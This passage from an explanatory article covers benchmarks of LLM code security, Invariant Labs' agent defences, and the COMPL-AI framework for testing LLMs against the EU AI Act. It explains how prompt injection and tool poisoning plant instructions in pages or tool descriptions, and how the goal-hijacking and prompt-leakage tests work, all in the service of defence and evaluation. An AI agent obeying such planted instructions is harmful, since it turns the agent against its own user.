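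Errors in the other direction also occurred. Von Arx and colleagues found that attacks meant to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious in both benchmarks, because the specifications did not define how much data a program had to handle. Vero and colleagues had written that the success of any attack "guarantees that the backend is insecure". Von Arx's group excluded these attacks from its main results, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

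| Model | Test | Correct | Correct and secure | Exploitable share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | BaxBench, original results | 61% | 37% | 39% |
| o1 | BaxBench, original results | 62% | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | BaxBench, without resource attacks | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 new applications, without resource attacks | 83% | 36% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | BaxBench, 2026 rerun | 52.6% | 34.2% | 35% |
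| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as a coding agent | BaxBench, 2026 rerun | 58.2% | 41.8% | 28% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, wrote working programs about equally often for the old and new applications, but far fewer of its programs for the new ones withstood attack. On the ten hardest applications, 25% of its programs were both correct and secure.

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini results come from *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a University at Buffalo review that also tested whether models know secure coding rules. Four systems answered thousands of questions about these rules, and each averaged at least 86.2% on each of the three rule collections, so ignorance of the rules cannot explain most of the failures. Adding a general security reminder to the prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's share of correct and secure programs on BaxBench only from 34.2% to 38.3%.

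Training can help too, but the evidence is mixed. SafeCoder, a method that Vechev's lab published in 2024, adds examples of secure and insecure code to a model's ordinary instruction training. In the tests by Patir and colleagues, it raised the BaxBench score of Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, from 3.8% to 8.4%, but the model's score on a benchmark of short functions fell from 41.2% to 40.3%.

Newer models still write insecure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to six coding agents in October 2026. The instructions described what the software should do but never mentioned security. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the programs worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share that both worked and withstood attack, at 25.1%. These scores are weak evidence about progress since BaxBench,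 because every task comes from a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the team favored difficult cases. But they show that strong agents often leave known kinds of vulnerability in working code when nobody asks them to consider security.

### AI agents and Invariant Labs

Agents can also cause harm while they run, because they read outside material and act on it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In a related attack called tool poisoning, the instructions are in the description of a tool the agent can use.

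Invariant Labs worked on defenses against such attacks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025), the company spun off from ETH Zurich in 2024 and built tools for observing, auditing and securing agents. It also did early work on tool poisoning and weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

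Invariant Labs' product Guardrails adds a security layer to an existing AI system. According to Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025), the layer draws on scans of the agent's tools and on information about what the agent is doing as it runs. Such a layer could, for example, stop an agent from emailing a private file just after reading an untrusted web page. The model itself does not have to recognize the attack, but someone has to anticipate which combinations of actions are dangerous.

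Snyk announced its purchase of Invariant Labs on 24 June 2025 and did not disclose the price. It had bought DeepCode, another company that Vechev co-founded, in 2020. Invariant's chief executive, Marc Fischer, said at the time of the sale that agents need "stronger security guarantees than traditional approaches" (Data Centre Solutions, *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs*).

Models have since become harder to attack in this way, but to very different degrees. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a benchmark in which an attacker with up to 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Even at that rate, an attacker who planted the same instructions where thousands of agents would read them could expect some agents to follow them.

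## COMPL-AI and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to resist attacks and avoid discrimination. It doesn't specify which tests developers should run or what result is good enough. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a set of tests for LLMs. Its 12 authors work at ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow, and Vechev is the last author.

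### What the Act requires, and when

The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems include those used in education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, check training data for bias, document the system, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

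The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include most well-known LLMs. These providers must document the model, including its evaluation results, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some of these models are so capable that the Act treats them as a systemic risk, and their providers must also carry out adversarial testing and protect the model against cyberattacks. If a company builds a high-risk system on top of an LLM, both sets of rules apply.

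In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up the required national authorities. It also gives providers whose systems were already on the market four extra months to start marking AI-generated content. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, two new bans on sexual imagery took effect on 2 December 2026.

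| Duty | Start date | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: documentation, copyright policy and, for systemic risk, testing and security | 2 August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | Yes, for new models |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes |
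| Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as education | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The dates for general-purpose models come from LatticeFlow AI's *The EU Code of Practice Explained*. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and ComplexDiscovery noted in summer 2026 that the office's full enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

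A Code of Practice gives providers of general-purpose models more detail on their duties. Independent experts drafted it with more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models. A longer chapter on safety and security has ten commitments and covers only models with systemic risk, which perhaps 5 to 15 companies provide. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, signatories must, for example, write a plan for finding and reducing systemic risks and notify the AI Office of it.

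### From the Act's wording to a score

Guldimann and colleagues wrote before the Code existed and worked from the Act itself. Because one LLM can fall into several legal categories, they combined the duties for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and models with systemic risk. They translated these duties into 18 technical requirements, which are model properties that developers might be able to measure. They tagged each requirement with the categories it applies to, so a company can find those relevant to its product.

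The team grouped the requirements under six ethical principles listed in the Act's introduction:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

The first has no technical requirements, because it concerns how people use and supervise a whole system. For the others, the team used existing benchmarks where it could and converted every result to a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

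COMPL-AI tags its "cyberattack resilience" requirement, for example, for both high-risk systems and models with systemic risk, because the Act sets security duties for each. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It lists adversarial examples as one threat, the same problem that the lab's certification work addressed for image classifiers. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

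Guldimann and colleagues evaluated the model without the software around it, so they narrowed cyberattacks to those that use text to manipulate an LLM. They chose two benchmarks, TensorTrust and LLM RuLES. TensorTrust uses attacks from an online game in which players tried to get past each other's instructions to an LLM. It measures resistance to goal hijacking, where an attacker's text makes the model abandon its instructions, and to prompt leakage, where the model reveals them. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios in which the model must follow simple rules, such as keeping a password secret, while a user tries to make it break them.

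Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 0.568 on TensorTrust and 0.64 on LLM RuLES, for an average of 0.60 in cyberattack resilience. Averaging that with its 0.77 for robustness and predictability gives 0.69 for technical robustness and safety. Its average across the five principles with requirements is 0.79.

Each step loses some of the law's meaning. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, but the calculation does not determine whether 0.60 is appropriate for a chatbot or for a system that grades exams. The attacks are also a fixed collection of handwritten prompts, so even a perfect score would not be a certificate. The final average also depends on the weighting, and Llama 3-70B gets 0.75 if each requirement counts equally instead of each principle.

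### Requirements without an adequate test

COMPL-AI has no benchmark for some of the Act's duties, including explainability. The Act's transparency principle calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", and Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where applicable, features that help explain its output. An LLM can write an explanation of its own answer, but this may not reflect how the model produced it. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that no adequate tool existed for explaining an LLM's output or for measuring how explainable it is. They gave no score and called for more research.

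They reached the same conclusion about corrigibility, which in this part of the Act means how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcome. Corrigibility has no agreed technical definition and depends heavily on the rest of the system.

Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. As a partial substitute for measuring interpretability, COMPL-AI tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. This helps a user decide when to trust an answer but doesn't show why the model gave it.

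COMPL-AI excludes requirements that have no score from the average, so being impossible to explain doesn't lower a model's average. By contrast, all 12 models scored 0 for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark.

### The 2024 evaluation

Guldimann and colleagues tested nine models with downloadable weights and three closed ones on up to 23 benchmarks each. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. Scores on some individual requirements varied far more. The table gives each model's size in billions of parameters after its name, where known.

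| Model | Capabilities | Robustness and predictability | Cyberattack resilience | Absence of bias | Fairness | User privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
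| Llama 3-8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Small models generally did worse on robustness and security, but age mattered too. Llama 3-8B resisted attacks better than Llama 2-70B, an older model almost nine times its size.

The robustness scores combine two abilities. One test adds typos, synonyms and other changes that keep a question's meaning, so the answer should stay the same, much as in local robustness. Every model tested this way kept at least 94% of its original accuracy. Another test shows the model a yes-or-no question with its answer, then changes the question so that the opposite answer is correct. GPT-4 Turbo got 87% of these right. Mistral-7B got only 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because it often repeated the first answer.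 The small models' main weakness was therefore failing to notice when a change affected the answer.

Missing tests also affect the comparison. Claude 3 Opus has results for only two of the five robustness tests. Its robustness score is nine points below GPT-4 Turbo's, but on those two tests the models are about one point apart.

All the models scored poorly on fairness, from 0.37 to 0.63, mostly because of one of the two tests. That test checks whether a model gives similar recommendations to people with different protected characteristics, and no model scored above 0.41. Different recommendations are not necessarily discrimination in the legal sense, however. The other test checks whether a model's judgments about people's income depend on their sex, and scores ranged from 0.68 to 1.00. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on income and 0.02 on recommendations, so its average of 0.51 describes neither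 result well.

The perfect privacy scores mean little. The test gives a model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it reproduces a memorized detail, such as an email address. Guldimann and colleagues did not have most models' training data, so they had to guess which people's details to look for. They call this test and a similar one for copyrighted books largely ineffective. Neither checks whether a model can infer personal details from a user's text, as the lab had shown a year earlier that GPT-4 could. Yet these two tests alone determine the privacy and data governance score, which makes up a fifth of each model's overall score.

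In 74 scenarios that tested whether a model would deny being human, Yi-34B did so only 36% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus always did. All 12 models scored at least 0.96 for avoiding harmful and toxic content, which the team attributes to developers' existing training for this purpose. The team argues that developers had concentrated on capabilities and neglected other properties the Act covers. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, had good capabilities but the lowest fairness score.

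### DeepSeek and the second version

On 4 February 2025, LatticeFlow AI published results for two small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made them by distillation, training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate its much larger R1. *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (LatticeFlow AI, 2025) reports that the two models ranked last for cybersecurity on the COMPL-AI leaderboard and below average for bias, but did well at avoiding toxic content.

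The comparison with the original Llama and Qwen models is more informative than the ranking, because it keeps size and design constant. The distilled models were more vulnerable to goal hijacking and prompt leakage and more biased than the originals, but less toxic. This suggests that further training can undo some safety properties while improving others. A company that adapts an open model should therefore test it again instead of relying on the original's scores.

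The announcements from LatticeFlow and INSAIT give rankings and directions of change but no scores, so they don't show how large the differences were. The results also don't apply to the full R1 model. LatticeFlow's chief executive, Petar Tsankov, mentioned "censorship" among the gaps, but none of the findings in the company's announcement concerns it.

The team has since rebuilt the suite on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models. As of March 2026, the project page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), listed 27 benchmarks, nine of them for capabilities. The list included harder tests, such as fixing bugs in real software, and a new group on honesty and factual accuracy. The two kinds of cyberattack test remained. There were no tests for copyright, user privacy or watermarks, the three requirements on which the 2024 models had scored almost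 identically. Removing tests that barely distinguish between models makes the averages more meaningful, but it leaves those three requirements unmeasured.

The developers also plan to cover the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter. They publish their latest results on a public leaderboard. They warn that scores from the two versions are not comparable, even for the same benchmark, because the new version runs some tests differently. A higher score in the new version therefore does not show that a model has improved since 2024.

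### Whether a score can show compliance

A COMPL-AI score has no legal force. Guldimann and colleagues describe the suite as unofficial, set no pass marks, and write that they cannot draw firm conclusions about compliance from the scores until official standards exist. They also acknowledge that they chose only a few benchmarks per requirement and that the suite inherits those benchmarks' flaws.

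Yet the same paper concludes that no model it examined fully complies with the Act, mainly because developers had published too little about their training data and methods. The two positions are compatible, since missing documentation can breach a duty even when there is no pass mark for scores. But the conclusion is still too strong. The team showed only that public information was not enough to demonstrate compliance. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so no developer could have breached them in 2024. The Act also lets companies give documentation to regulators and business customers without publishing it, and the paper concedes that such information might show better compliance.

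A low score doesn't necessarily mean a breach of the Act either. Mistral-7B's 0.27 for cyberattack resilience relates to duties for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the systemic-risk category is meant for the most capable models. For general-purpose models, the Act mostly requires providers to evaluate their models and document the results, so honestly reporting a poor result could help a provider comply.

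Another difficulty is that many of the Act's duties concern whole systems rather than models alone. A company can put a filter around a weak model, or give a strong model access to data it should not have. One alternative is to test models in realistic situations. MolTrust's *Frontier AI just got graded on EU law. Nobody passed* (2026) describes a test by the Aithos Foundation that used 13 leading models as agents in ten scenarios. The best model followed the tested rules of the AI Act and EU data protection law in 63% of cases, and the worst in 7%. This test is closer to how companies use AI, but ten scenarios cover few uses, and someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

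The legal route to showing compliance is to meet harmonised standards, technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A high-risk system that meets them gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies with the duties the standards cover. The European Parliament and Council point out that even the official Code of Practice does not have this effect. COMPL-AI could help standards writers by showing which duties they can already turn into tests. The delay to these standards was a main reason for the postponement, so the gap the project identified in 2024 turned out to be a practical problem for the law.

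### The Commission, LatticeFlow and Vechev

When COMPL-AI launched on 16 October 2024, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed it "as a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements", according to INSAIT (2024). He praised the attempt but did not approve the tests or the scores.

LatticeFlow AI uses the response in its marketing. *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance*, a page on which the company also promotes its commercial platform, describes COMPL-AI as "welcomed by the EU AI Office". The page says the platform delivers "hard evidence to prove compliance", a much stronger promise than the paper makes for its benchmarks.

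LatticeFlow AI benefits if customers believe that popular models fall short, and three of its co-founders, Vechev, Tsankov and Pavol Bielik, co-wrote the paper. About a week after the launch, LatticeFlow AI (2024) announced roughly $3 million in Swiss public funding for its assessment product. When the company joined the EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group, Tsankov promised to argue for "lean, actionable regulatory rules" and to keep COMPL-AI open source, LatticeFlow AI reported.

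The results may still be right despite this interest. Anyone can check them by running the code, and the 2024 paper reported scores for every benchmark, including those that expose its weaknesses. The DeepSeek announcement deserves more caution because it gave no figures and came from a company that sells such assessments.

At the launch, Vechev invited other researchers to refine the interpretation of the Act and add benchmarks. He said the approach could extend to future laws, making it "a valuable tool for organizations working across different jurisdictions". He did not discuss whether the Act's rules are right or whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
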